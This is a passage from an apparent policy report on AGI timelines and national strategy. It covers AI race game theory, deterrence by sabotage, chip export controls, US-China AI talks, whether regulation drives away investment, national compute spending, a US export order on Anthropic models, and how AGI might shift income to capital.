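If b is larger than c, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. But if both race, each gets −2c, whereas each would get 0 if both held back. For example, if b is 10 and c is 4, each loses 8 when both race. If c is larger than b, each country does better by holding back, even if its rival races.

A short timeline probably makes a lead more valuable, because AI is about to start improving itself, and increases the danger, because safety research is less advanced. Two officials who both expect AGI in 2028 can therefore recommend opposite policies without either making a logical error, because they can disagree about how long a lead would last and how likely a catastrophe is.

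*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) gets a similar result from a series of games between the United States and China. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but in the simplest game both countries sabotage each other. Adding repeated rounds, AI "wonder weapons" or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes accumulating dangers such as misuse and misalignment, which amounts to raising c.

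Beliefs about whether AGI would give a first-mover advantage also affect how carefully governments decide. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants who expected such an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the US government's normal procedures.

If AGI is twenty years away, both arguments are weaker. A few months' lead today would hardly affect who built it first, and governments would have time to develop the verification technology that an agreement needs.

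### A model of the race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much faster developers go when they compete. It models three companies in one country, but rival governments face some of the same incentives.

Each company chooses what share of its compute to spend on making its AI more capable, and keeps that share fixed from the Automated Coder until TED-AI. A larger share gets the company to TED-AI sooner but leaves less time for safety research to reduce the danger. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three companies. The fastest company is also more likely to win a commercial prize, and a year's head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

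Let V be the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the total hazard. Each company keeps slowing down until V falls to a certain level:

companies racing: V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

one rule for all companies: V = r

Gan sets the number of companies (N) at 3, the monthly discount rate (r) at 0.25 percent, the amount a month's head start improves the odds of winning (κ) at 0.075, and the prize's share of everything at stake (π) at 0.5. With these values, a racing company accepts another month of delay only if V is at least 8.3 percent. Under a common rule, a V of 0.25 percent is enough.

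The difference arises because a racing company counts only a third of the hazard it creates, since the other two companies bear the rest, and because it worries that it will lose the prize if it delays. A rule that delays everyone leaves each company's odds of winning unchanged.

| | Compute for capability research | Months to TED-AI | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
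| They compete, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Common rule, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The top row is an assumption based on the AI Futures Project's guesses. Gan set κ so that the companies would race at the speed in that row. The model's result is the gap between this row and the others.

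For national strategy, the row with a 12-month limit matters most. If a foreign rival were a year behind, American companies could not delay much longer than that without losing the lead. A purely American rule would then cut the risk from 75 to 47 percent, and cutting it much further would require the rival's cooperation. Gan also finds that one company slowing down by itself achieves much less than a common rule, because its competitors only partly match its slowdown.

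As in Gan's model of the risk ceiling, delay helps only if safety research makes progress. Without progress, even a common rule would not slow anyone. Applying the results to countries also requires guessing what governments want. A government might care much more about beating its rival than a company cares about winning a market, which would speed up the race, but it might also care more about its citizens' survival.

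### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

Sullivan and Feldman argue that people who sound confident about AI strategy are usually assuming answers to three questions:

- Will AI progress to superintelligence, or will it stay "bounded and jagged", brilliant at some tasks, poor at others and eventually up against limits?
- Will breakthroughs be easy or hard for a rival to copy?
- Is China racing to the frontier, or planning to imitate American advances and spread them cheaply?

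The answers combine into eight possible worlds, each with its own American policy.

| World | AI progress | Copying | China | Main American policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Mobilise to get there first, and guard the technology |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Keep the lead, pace development for safety and share access with allies |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Race defensively and prepare the country for attacks |
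| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Consider holding back, or use a brief lead to strengthen defences |
| 5 | Bounded | Hard | Racing | Fund research and manufacturing for the long term, and adopt AI widely |
| 6 | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Concentrate on safety and shared prosperity |
| 7 | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Spread American systems abroad as fast as possible |
| 8 | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Compete on deployment, as countries did over 5G |

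World One might require a new Manhattan Project. The government would coordinate the laboratories, perhaps using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence. It would have to decide whether to merge the laboratories into one secure project or keep several competing. It would also tighten export controls as far as it could enforce them, and protect model weights and data centres from theft and sabotage. Sullivan and Feldman suggest that Washington and Beijing might also agree to limit development while safety catches up, but Sullivan and Feldman expect mutual distrust and difficult verification to make any agreement fragile.

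In World Seven, China is also racing, but most of these policies would be a waste. Secrecy achieves little if a rival can copy each breakthrough quickly, so the United States might do better to publish safe versions of its models or license them widely. The US government would help American companies build data centres and networks abroad to keep other countries from depending on Chinese systems. Export controls would matter less, and in extreme cases could hurt the United States. Private investors would be reluctant to pay for expensive research that competitors could soon copy.

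So publishing a frontier model could be sensible in World Seven and disastrous in World One. Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to plan for the world they think most likely, then check that their policies would also work in the most dangerous ones. Intelligence agencies would watch for signs that a different world was becoming more likely, and officials would prefer policies they could reverse.

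This helps show what people are assuming, but it leaves out the date. World One in 2028 and World One in 2045 need different policies, because by 2045 China would have had seventeen more years to build what the United States refuses to sell it. None of the three questions covers whether anyone could control a superintelligence. Sullivan and Feldman would add a choice between beneficial and dangerous superintelligence only once superintelligence was clearly within reach. For people who favour restraint, that is already the main question, and if superintelligence would be dangerous, mobilising to build it first is a mistake.

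### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes to stop countries racing by ensuring that none can win. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a country made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with covert cyberattacks and, in the extreme, bomb the data centres. Knowing this, no country would make the attempt. The paper argues that AI projects are so easy to sabotage that countries already deter one another in this way.

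The proposal is attractive if AGI is near, because it relies only on each government's fear of being dominated and requires no treaty or trust.

The main objection to MAIM is that a country would have to act before it could be sure of the danger. It must strike first, based on intelligence about what is happening inside a rival's laboratory, whereas in nuclear deterrence it retaliates after an attack that everyone can see. Even METR, working with Anthropic's own data, could only guess how much AI had sped up the company's research, and a foreign spy agency would normally know less. The country might therefore act too late, or start a war over a data centre used mostly to serve customers.

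The threat also gives every country a reason to hide its best work, which makes mistakes more likely. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to make their threats clear in advance and to put data centres far from cities. This would reduce the damage from a mistake, but governments would still have to recognise when to act. They might manage that if the last stage of development took 18 months, but probably not if it took a few weeks.

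### The AGI Rideout strategy

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) take a less aggressive approach in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Their plan is meant to get the United States through the transition without a disaster, above all a war with China, and not to win the race or slow it. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and find ways to counter a rival's new AI weapons as they appear.

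The name comes from nuclear strategy. In the 1950s, American and Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack that would destroy their weapons, so in a crisis each had a reason to fire first. By the late 1960s, enough of each side's weapons could survive an attack that both felt safe waiting. Frelinger and Mueller hope resilience would calm the AI rivalry in the same way. If the United States could cope with a Chinese breakthrough, it wouldn't have to respond to every rumour of one.

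In an interview with RAND (2026), the interviewees compared the transition to AGI to shooting unmapped rapids, where much of the skill is keeping the boat upright. Mueller said governments have limited influence over how fast the technology advances and can't see far ahead.

Most resilience measures would be useful whenever AGI arrived, a great advantage over MAIM. The strategy's weakest assumption is that a country can cope if another builds AGI first. Nuclear submarines gave both superpowers a force that could survive a first strike, but nobody knows what the equivalent would be against a much more capable AI. If the first AGI gave its owner a decisive lead, resilience might fail when the country needed it.

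The strategy also does little about loss of control, since the United States could survive every Chinese breakthrough and still lose control of an American system. Frelinger and Mueller focus on geopolitics and accept that AI raises other concerns. They expect AI to develop unevenly, so the transition may last longer than many people imagine. Their strategy therefore depends less on when AGI arrives than on how quickly AI improves around that time.

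### Chip export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips and to the machines that make them. The case for these controls depends heavily on when AGI arrives. They reduce China's compute immediately, which matters a great deal if AGI is near. But they also push Chinese customers towards Chinese chips, which over a decade could help create an industry that the United States can't restrict.

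Some invented numbers show the trade-off. Suppose that without controls China would always have half as much compute as the United States. Controls cut this to a fifth, but the extra demand for Chinese chips then raises the ratio by a proportion g each year. After t years:

China's compute ÷ America's compute = 0.2 × (1 + g)^t

| Yearly increase in the ratio (g) | AGI in 2 years | AGI in 5 years | AGI in 10 years | Controls backfire after |
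|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22% | 26% | 33% | 19 years |
| 15% | 26% | 40% | 81% | 6.6 years |
| 25% | 31% | 61% | 186% | 4.1 years |

The controls help the United States at all three rates if AGI arrives in two years, but only at the slowest rate if it arrives in ten. The example exaggerates the danger of backfiring, though, because it counts all the growth of China's chip industry as an effect of the controls. The Chinese government set up a national fund for chipmakers in 2014, eight years before the controls, so much of that growth might have happened without them.

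The available evidence on the compute gap is dated. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI computing performance and China about 15 percent. If China's compute doubled every six months, the rate Gan assumes for AI companies, it would match the May 2025 US level in about 14 months. The controls can't explain the whole gap, since American companies also spend heavily on AI, with private investment exceeding $109 billion in 2024.

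Chinese companies can also use American chips in other countries. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that exporters would need a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. The rule was meant to stop Chinese companies from using data centres in those countries. If that use was large enough to justify a new rule, China had access to more compute than the chips inside its borders provided.

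The evidence on the growth of Chinese chipmaking is mixed. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced chip made in China despite the controls, and in 2024 Beijing put another 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) into its chip funds. But a country that can make good phone chips can't necessarily make millions of competitive AI chips. Beijing also reacted angrily to the November rule and threatened countermeasures, which suggests that Chinese companies still value American chips.

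American policy doesn't follow any one timeline. Officials talk about winning a race, but the government has allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China under licence, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted. Trump suggested in November that Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips could follow in two or three years, once they are no longer the best.

Selling China older chips, such as Blackwells, could be a reasonable compromise. If AGI arrives in 2028, the chips will probably reach China too late to help it much. If AGI takes longer, the sales will keep some Chinese customers from switching to Chinese suppliers. But the compromise fails if Chinese chips are as good as Blackwells by then, and the older chips would still add to China's total compute.

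Controls on chipmaking machines make more sense for a government that expects AGI to be a long way off, because they slow China's chip industry, which controls on chips encourage. They can also backfire, since China can learn to build its own machines, but that would probably take longer than learning to make its own chips.

How well both kinds of control work also depends on how China catches up. Sullivan and Feldman think chip controls would become essentially useless if China developed a good alternative to American chips. If China instead caught up by stealing models or by distillation, which means training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one, controls could still delay China somewhat.

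### Is China racing for AGI?

China's published policy puts more weight on diffusion. In its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, the State Council told industries and public services to adopt AI and set a target of more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and devices by 2027. China also has much less compute than the United States, which is another reason to concentrate on using AI well.

Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek says it is trying to build AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called superintelligence the ultimate goal. Both kinds of evidence can be accurate, because a government can promote adoption while companies try to build the most advanced AI. Neither shows what the government may be doing in secret.

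In early December 2026, senior Chinese experts rejected Amodei and Altman's 30 November calls to slow down AI, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, said development mattered most. He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted safety standards and mandatory incident reports like those in civil aviation.

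These remarks don't show that China is racing. A country that is behind has reason to oppose a slowdown that might keep it behind, and a country mainly interested in diffusion would also object to unnecessary limits. Nor do the remarks show indifference to short timelines. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the discussion, said that AI had already begun to improve itself.

On balance, the public evidence fits a Chinese government that promotes diffusion and Chinese companies that are trying to keep up with the frontier, but that could change quickly. Sullivan and Feldman expect that if the United States reached superintelligence first, China would start racing "overnight". China might start sooner if its leaders came to believe the short forecasts, and American officials who describe AI as a race that only one country can win make an earlier start more likely. An American strategy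 that assumes China isn't racing could therefore become obsolete just as AGI gets close.

### The US–China AI dialogue

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to hold regular talks on AI. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said a meeting would take place by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments also agreed to set up a channel to warn each other about serious AI incidents.

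United Daily News's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* describes a September meeting in the United States, led by Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, as the first round of the China-US AI dialogue, and gives 27 November as the date of the next. It isn't clear whether the November round took place or what it produced.

According to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the United States wanted to prevent misunderstandings, exchange good methods for testing advanced models before release, and keep people in charge of the technology.

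Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to VOA, no written statement from the talks included this. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) was more general, quoting Xi as wanting AI to remain under human control at all times.

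Even if both governments keep the military promise, it restricts how they use AI, not how fast anyone develops it. Trump has spoken of "joint guardrails" and moderate regulation, but said he would oppose rules that destroyed trillions of dollars of value. The chip dispute remained unresolved, and the two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

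The incident channel may be the most valuable result so far, if the two governments use it. If OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese company in July, Beijing might have mistaken the attack for an American government operation. A quick call could have prevented a dangerous response, whether AGI was two years away or thirty.

Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, proposed that the next round of discussions cover what developers must do before they release a system. The parties may be able to agree on that without settling who should slow down. Gong and Amodei disagree about pace, but both want AI safety rules modelled on aviation.

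## Whether regulation drives AI investment away

Governments compete for AI companies, even with their allies. A common argument against regulating early is that investors and developers move to whichever country has the laxest rules, so the country that regulates first loses money, skilled workers and eventually its influence over how anyone builds AI. If AGI is near, the loss could be permanent, because a country without a leading laboratory in 2028 might never get one.

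Regulation drives AI investment away only if the rules cost a company more than moving would. A company won't leave to save $20 million a year in compliance costs if the move would delay its next model by a month and cost it $100 million. Moving must also free the company from the rules, and often it doesn't.

### Draghi's argument about Europe

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, made the best-known version of this argument in a report for the European Commission. In a passage that Collison reproduces in *Draghi on Europe*, the report lists about 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators of digital networks. Draghi objects to laws that dictate companies' practices to prevent harms that may never happen, and he gives the AI Act as an example. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) notes that he also criticises unclear overlaps between the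 Act and the EU's privacy law.

Some of Mario Draghi's complaints are about having too many different rules rather than rules that are too strict. According to Lawfare, he thinks that costly procedures in separate national systems discourage inventors from protecting their ideas and selling across Europe. A single EU law could help with that, even if it were fairly strict. He also doesn't blame regulation alone. The European Commission's *The future of European competitiveness* summarises his report and lists slowing productivity, an ageing population, rising energy costs and global competition among Europe's problems.

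The Spanish research institute Funcas reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the AI Act. Its *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) argues that implementing the Act would make Europe less dependent on American companies in the long run, provided the EU also reformed its capital markets. Funcas worries that postponing the Act would weaken the "Brussels effect", the tendency of EU rules to become global standards. Investors may well value clear rules, but the EU has already postponed some of the Act's main duties, so they can't be sure what the rules will be.

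### The argument for one American rule

In the United States, opponents of state AI laws make a similar argument about investment. Almost 40 states have their own AI rules, according to *The EU AI Act*, a defence of the European law on the Effective Altruism Forum, and the Trump administration says that this patchwork slows innovation. A company that sells software nationwide has to check what each state requires. If following each law cost $100,000 a year, following 40 would cost $4 million, which a large laboratory could easily afford but a start-up with ten employees couldn't.

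This is a good reason to want one federal law, but not necessarily a lenient one. Blocking state laws without replacing them would reduce compliance costs further, but it would also remove the protection those laws provide.

The argument is also weaker for laws on frontier AI than for laws on hiring software or chatbots, which can apply to small companies. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois closely resemble one another and mainly bind the largest developers, though a start-up may still struggle with dozens of other state laws.

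### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The best evidence on regulation and investment comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law passed in April 2016 and enforced from May 2018. In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) analysed 97,717 investment deals from 2014 to 2019. They compared the change in investment in Europe with the change in the United States, so a worldwide boom or slump shouldn't affect the result. They also controlled for local unemployment, prices, interest rates and income.

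| Investment in European start-ups | Estimated fall after enforcement began |
|---|---|
| Number of deals led by American investors | 21% |
| Amount invested in those deals | 13% |
| Number of deals led by European investors | 13%, but weak evidence |
| American-led deals in data-related start-ups | 25% |
| American-led deals in other start-ups | 15% |
| American-led deals in start-ups raising money for the first time | 23% |
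| American-led follow-on deals | 16% |

The pattern fits the idea that the law caused the fall. American investors knew less about European regulation, and new companies that relied on data had the most to lose from it. The average distance between European start-ups and their lead investors also fell by 14 percent. Americans more often joined deals as junior partners, presumably leaving European investors to handle the regulators.

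Investment fell significantly only once regulators could enforce the law in 2018, two years after it passed. Jia and colleagues emphasise that start-ups didn't know what would count as compliance, partly because the large platforms they relied on announced their own plans only around May 2018. The decline in American deals reached 26 percent during the first ten months of enforcement, then shrank to about 15 percent by the end of 2019. So uncertainty about compliance may have caused part of the decline, and AI legislators could reduce this effect by publishing standards before companies have to comply.

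The 21 percent figure comes from an unusual comparison between American-led deals in Europe and European-led deals in America, so it also depends on what European investors did. When the economists looked only at deals without European investors, they got a similar result, about 19 percent. But if American investors moved money from Europe to America, this second comparison includes both the loss in Europe and the gain in America, which exaggerates Europe's loss. Anything else that made American start-ups more attractive around that time, such as the US corporate tax cut that took effect in January 2018, could also affect the result.

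NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) estimates that the EU lost about $1.58 billion a year in deals involving American investors, but the evidence for a fall in that total is weak by the usual statistical standards. The study didn't measure what Europeans gained from better privacy. It is a working paper that hasn't been peer-reviewed, and it discloses that two of its four authors received support from the Data Catalyst Institute.

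An earlier peer-reviewed paper by three of the same economists, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, also found that European start-ups did worse than those in the rest of the world. So the evidence that GDPR reduced venture investment is fairly good, at least for the first year and a half. There is much less evidence about the AI Act. Early attempts to measure its effect on start-ups have produced conflicting results, and most of its duties for high-risk systems haven't taken effect.

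Even a similar effect would explain very little of the gap between the EU and the United States in AI investment. According to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, AI companies in the United States attracted $194 billion of venture capital in 2025, and those in the EU attracted $15.8 billion. If regulation had cut the EU figure by 13 percent, the EU would otherwise have attracted about $18 billion, still about $176 billion less than the United States. The loss could grow over time, because a start-up that never finds its first investor can't become a large company ten years later, but it would have to grow enormously to explain the gap.

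### Capital, talent, power and customers

Europe had a shortage of venture capital long before the AI Act. Jia and colleagues report that over the past decade annual venture investment averaged 0.2 percent of GDP in the EU and 0.7 percent in the United States. Since 2013, the United States has had 137 venture funds larger than $1 billion, while the EU has had 11. A European start-up that needs a very large sum therefore often has to raise it abroad, whatever the local AI law requires.

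Talent is also concentrated. Draghi counts three EU research institutions among the world's top 50 by publications in leading science journals, compared with 21 in the US and 15 in China. Researchers want to work near other researchers and several possible employers, so a region with leading laboratories can attract new ones more easily.

The availability of electricity matters more to where companies put data centres than to where they put laboratories. A company can keep its researchers in San Francisco and train its models in Texas, so a government can attract data centres without attracting the people who decide what to build.

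Venture capital flows in 2025 don't fit the simple claim that regulation drives investment away. The OECD found that European AI companies received $15.8 billion, slightly more than the $14.5 billion EU investors put into AI worldwide. Britain has no comprehensive AI law, yet its AI companies received $13.8 billion, less than the $20.7 billion its investors put in. London is a financial centre that invests all over the world, so this comparison doesn't show that regulation attracts money.

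A few deals can also change these totals substantially. Three investments made up about half of the British total. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) gives a similar warning about European figures. It reports that infrastructure took 65 percent of European AI venture capital in 2025 but only 28 percent in the data for EU member countries, because most of the larger figure was cross-border investment. When someone compares two countries' laws with their venture totals for a single year, a difference in the totals may come from one data centre rather than from the laws.

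California is a counterexample to the claim that any regulation drives AI investment away. Companies in the San Francisco Bay Area raised $126 billion in 2025, about 60 percent of the world's AI funding, according to Crunchbase and HumanX figures reported by TechBriefly (2026). Leading laboratories stayed after the state passed SB 53 that September, but the 2025 figures are weak evidence of the law's effect because it applied only from January 2026. The plans and reports it requires also cost a large developer very little. California's experience suggests that an established AI centre can adopt light rules without driving investment away. It doesn't show that the state could impose a six-month pause without losing any developers, or that a country with no leading laboratories could still attract one after passing the same law.

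Law can also help a region attract talent. California has long refused to enforce most contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, and many economists credit this rule with part of Silicon Valley's success. Employers might have preferred the opposite rule, but that would have made it harder for their employees to start new companies.

### Which rules a company can escape by moving

Moving lets a developer escape a rule only if the rule depends on where the developer works, and many AI laws depend instead on where it sells. According to *The EU AI Act is a good start but falls short* (2024), one aim of the AI Act is to make AI systems on the EU market safe and lawful. An American company that sells hiring software in France has to follow the Act, and so does a French company that moves to Texas but keeps its French customers.

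| Rule | What makes it apply | Can a company escape by moving its work? |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for hiring software | Selling or using the software in the EU | No |
| GDPR | Serving people in the EU | No |
| New York's frontier AI law | Developing, deploying or operating a model in New York | Only if it also stops offering the model there |
| A national limit on compute for AI research | Doing the research in that country | Yes |
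| A national waiting period before a company uses a new model internally | Using the model in that country | Yes |

The GDPR study seems to contradict this, because GDPR also applied to American companies with European customers, yet investors still turned away from European start-ups. A likely explanation is that young companies usually sell at home first. A start-up in Boston could grow for years before it needed European customers, while one in Berlin needed them immediately. So a rule based on sales can discourage local investment even though moving wouldn't help the company.

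Rules that apply to any company selling in a market work best for governments with large markets. Draghi (2024), in *The future of European competitiveness*, puts the EU's single market at 440 million consumers and about 17 percent of the world economy. *An Analysis of European Data and AI Regulations for Automotive Organizations* (2024) argues that the EU's AI rules will carry less weight than its privacy rules because Europe does much less AI research and investment than the United States. This argument is not very convincing for products, because Europe had none of the largest social networks when it passed GDPR, and its influence over them came from their European customers.

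The argument is much stronger for rules on development. A company might use an AI system that does research only inside its own laboratory, where rules on sales would not apply. The strictest proposals from people who expect AGI soon, such as limits on compute and waiting periods for internal use, are therefore the easiest to escape by moving. Europe could pass all of them without affecting a laboratory in California. The American government could enforce them there, but companies might then train their models abroad.

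Legislators can make some development rules harder to escape by attaching them to sales. The preamble to the AI Act, for example, says that companies offering general-purpose models in the EU should respect EU copyright rules wherever they train the models. A government could also require proof of safe development before a company sells a model. That would give companies a reason to follow the rules abroad, but only if they wanted to sell the model. Inspectors would also need access to laboratories in other countries.

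For the United States, the threat of losing laboratories is also less serious than it sounds. A company that left would have to move its staff, find enough electricity and obtain chips that the US government could refuse to let it export. The leading companies would probably accept a fairly demanding law rather than do all that. A small country has no such advantage, so it has good reason to concentrate on rules about how AI is used and to seek agreements with the countries where developers work.

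### What governments are buying

Governments outside the United States and China are spending public money on compute to attract AI or to depend less on other countries for it. Their announcements are hard to compare because some are budgets, some include private money that governments hope for, and some are plans for electrical capacity.

| Place | Official plan | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
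| EU | InvestAI, announced in 2025, aims to mobilise €200 billion, including a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories" | Very large computing centres, with companies paying much of the cost |
| Britain | Up to £2 billion for public computing by 2030, in the government's 2025 compute roadmap | Supercomputers, mainly for researchers, with a twentyfold increase in AI computing capacity |
| India | 10,372 crore rupees (about $1.2 billion) over five years; more than 38,000 chips available by late 2025 | Subsidised access to chips that private companies own |
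| United Arab Emirates | A planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, announced with the US government in 2025 | Data centres that also serve American companies |
| Saudi Arabia | Humain, an AI company launched in 2025 and owned by the state's investment fund | Data centres, Arabic models and AI services |

The European figure of €200 billion, which also appears in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), is the easiest to misread because European officials expected roughly three quarters of it to come from private investors rather than public budgets. The Gulf states' spending is hard to measure because state-owned companies invest together with foreign ones.

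Britain and India are buying access to compute for people who couldn't otherwise afford it. A university laboratory or a start-up can use it to test models, build a medical tool or train a model in a local language, but it isn't enough to compete with the leading American laboratories. Britain's £2 billion is less than 3 percent of the $109 billion that venture investors put into AI infrastructure companies in 2025 alone, by the OECD's count.

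The EU's gigafactories and the Gulf campuses are closer to the scale that frontier developers need, but a large computing centre isn't enough to create a frontier laboratory. The European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025) makes recommendations on capital, corporate involvement and links between companies, which suggests that start-ups would need investors and customers even with public computing centres. Europe does have one large developer, the French company Mistral AI. It raised €1.7 billion in 2025, after the AI Act had become law, in a round led by ASML, a Dutch company that makes chip-manufacturing machines.

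### A cluster bought now may miss AGI

How much a government should spend on chips depends on when it expects AGI. Suppose that it spends 100 on a computing centre:

- 70 goes on chips with a useful life of five years.
- 30 goes on a grid connection, buildings and staff training that remain useful for much longer.

The whole investment is available if AGI arrives in year three. By year ten, the first chips will be obsolete, and the government will have compute only if it has spent another 70 on replacements. If the computing power that a given sum buys doubles every two and a half years, the replacements will be four times as powerful as the first chips.

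Let p be the chance that AGI arrives within five years, and B the benefit of having national compute when it does. If the chips had no other use, buying them now would be worthwhile only if

p × B > 70

B would have to be more than 350 at a 20 percent chance, or more than 140 at a 50 percent chance. A minister who expects AGI by 2030 can therefore justify a much larger purchase than one who expects it in 2045, even if they agree about how valuable compute will be.

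If researchers and hospitals would get 50 of value from the chips through other uses, AGI has to justify only the remaining 20, so the necessary B falls to 100 at a 20 percent chance. This favours clusters that many people will use immediately over ones that a government keeps mainly for a future emergency.

A government that is unsure when AGI will arrive is better off spending on grid capacity and skills than on chips. A grid connection that took seven years to build can power whatever chips are best in year ten, and engineers who learned on old machines can run new ones. But the government may then be unable to buy chips when it wants them, because other countries want them too or the United States refuses an export licence. A modest cluster now, with enough power and space to expand, is a reasonable compromise. It leaves a country poorly equipped if AGI comes in two years, but most countries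 couldn't buy a frontier cluster in that time anyway.

### The day Washington cut off foreign users

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US export-control order that led it to withdraw Fable 5. The order made no exception for allies. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it also covered the company's Mythos 5 model and applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

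Anthropic believed that officials were worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards that could help people find software vulnerabilities. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence, that the method was narrow, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. The company had an obvious interest in minimising the danger, but foreign customers lost access before anyone outside the government could judge who was right.

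National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* points out that earlier controls had covered chips and the tools for making them. A business in Germany that had built a product on Fable 5 had to find another model, even though Germany is an American ally and the business had done nothing wrong.

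The order also complicates the claim that investors prefer countries without AI laws. The United States had no comprehensive federal AI law, yet its government interrupted a leading company's sales without a published standard or a public hearing. In Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), Yao Xu and Guo Borui argue that Anthropic's support for American national strategy hadn't protected it from the order's effects. A law that specified when officials could block a model and how a company could appeal might reduce this risk for investors, because companies could plan for it.

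National compute would have helped other governments only a little in June, though building it is the natural response. A European data centre couldn't have run Fable 5 without the model's weights, which Anthropic controlled. It could have run an open model, but that model would probably have been less capable, and customers could already switch to Anthropic's older models or another company's. National compute is more useful as a fallback if Washington restricts many models at once.

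Who owns the data centre also matters. The US government can cut off access to a model in an afternoon, but it can't easily take back chips that a European government already owns. If an American company owns the chips, Washington can give that company orders, so a data centre in Frankfurt may offer less independence than its location suggests.

Allies could instead negotiate for access. They might ask the United States to give notice before it restricts a model and to let trusted hospitals, banks and power companies keep using it under supervision. Some could offer something in return, such as the Dutch machines that chipmakers need. An agreement would cost far less than a frontier cluster and would be useful whenever AGI arrived. But an American president might ignore it in an emergency, and access to the best model would matter most if AGI had just arrived. A government that relies mainly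 on an agreement therefore has a reason to own enough compute to run essential services on an open model.

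## Who would own what AGI produces

A country can own many data centres while most of its citizens have no share of what AI earns. Most people live on wages. Economists divide national income into the labour share, which goes to workers, and the capital share, which goes to the owners of companies, machines, buildings and land. If AGI could do nearly all work, most income might go to the people who owned the AI, and everyone else would need to become an owner before it arrived.

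### Why income could move from workers to owners

The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel write in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that the capital share of income in rich countries has historically been between 20 and 40 percent. They think it has stayed in that range because production needs both workers and machines. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so when owners buy more equipment, each piece earns less, while workers with better equipment earn more.

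The strength of this effect depends on how easily producers can replace workers with machines, which economists measure with a number called the elasticity of substitution (σ). In a common simplified model,

capital income ÷ wages = c × (machines per worker)^((σ − 1) ÷ σ)

where c is a constant. Suppose that owners get 40 and workers 60, and the number of machines per worker then rises tenfold. If σ is 0.5, the capital share falls from 40 to 6 percent, because workers are now scarce. If σ is 2, the capital share rises to 68 percent.

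Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies to show that American producers have not found it easy to replace workers. They expect advanced AI and robotics to change this, because machines could then use tools without workers.

A lower labour share doesn't necessarily make workers poorer. If the share fell from 60 to 10 percent but output grew more than sixfold, total wages would still rise. Wages depend heavily on how quickly AI takes over tasks. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) simulates four ways this could happen.

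| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Slow and continuing | Rise roughly in line with the returns to capital |
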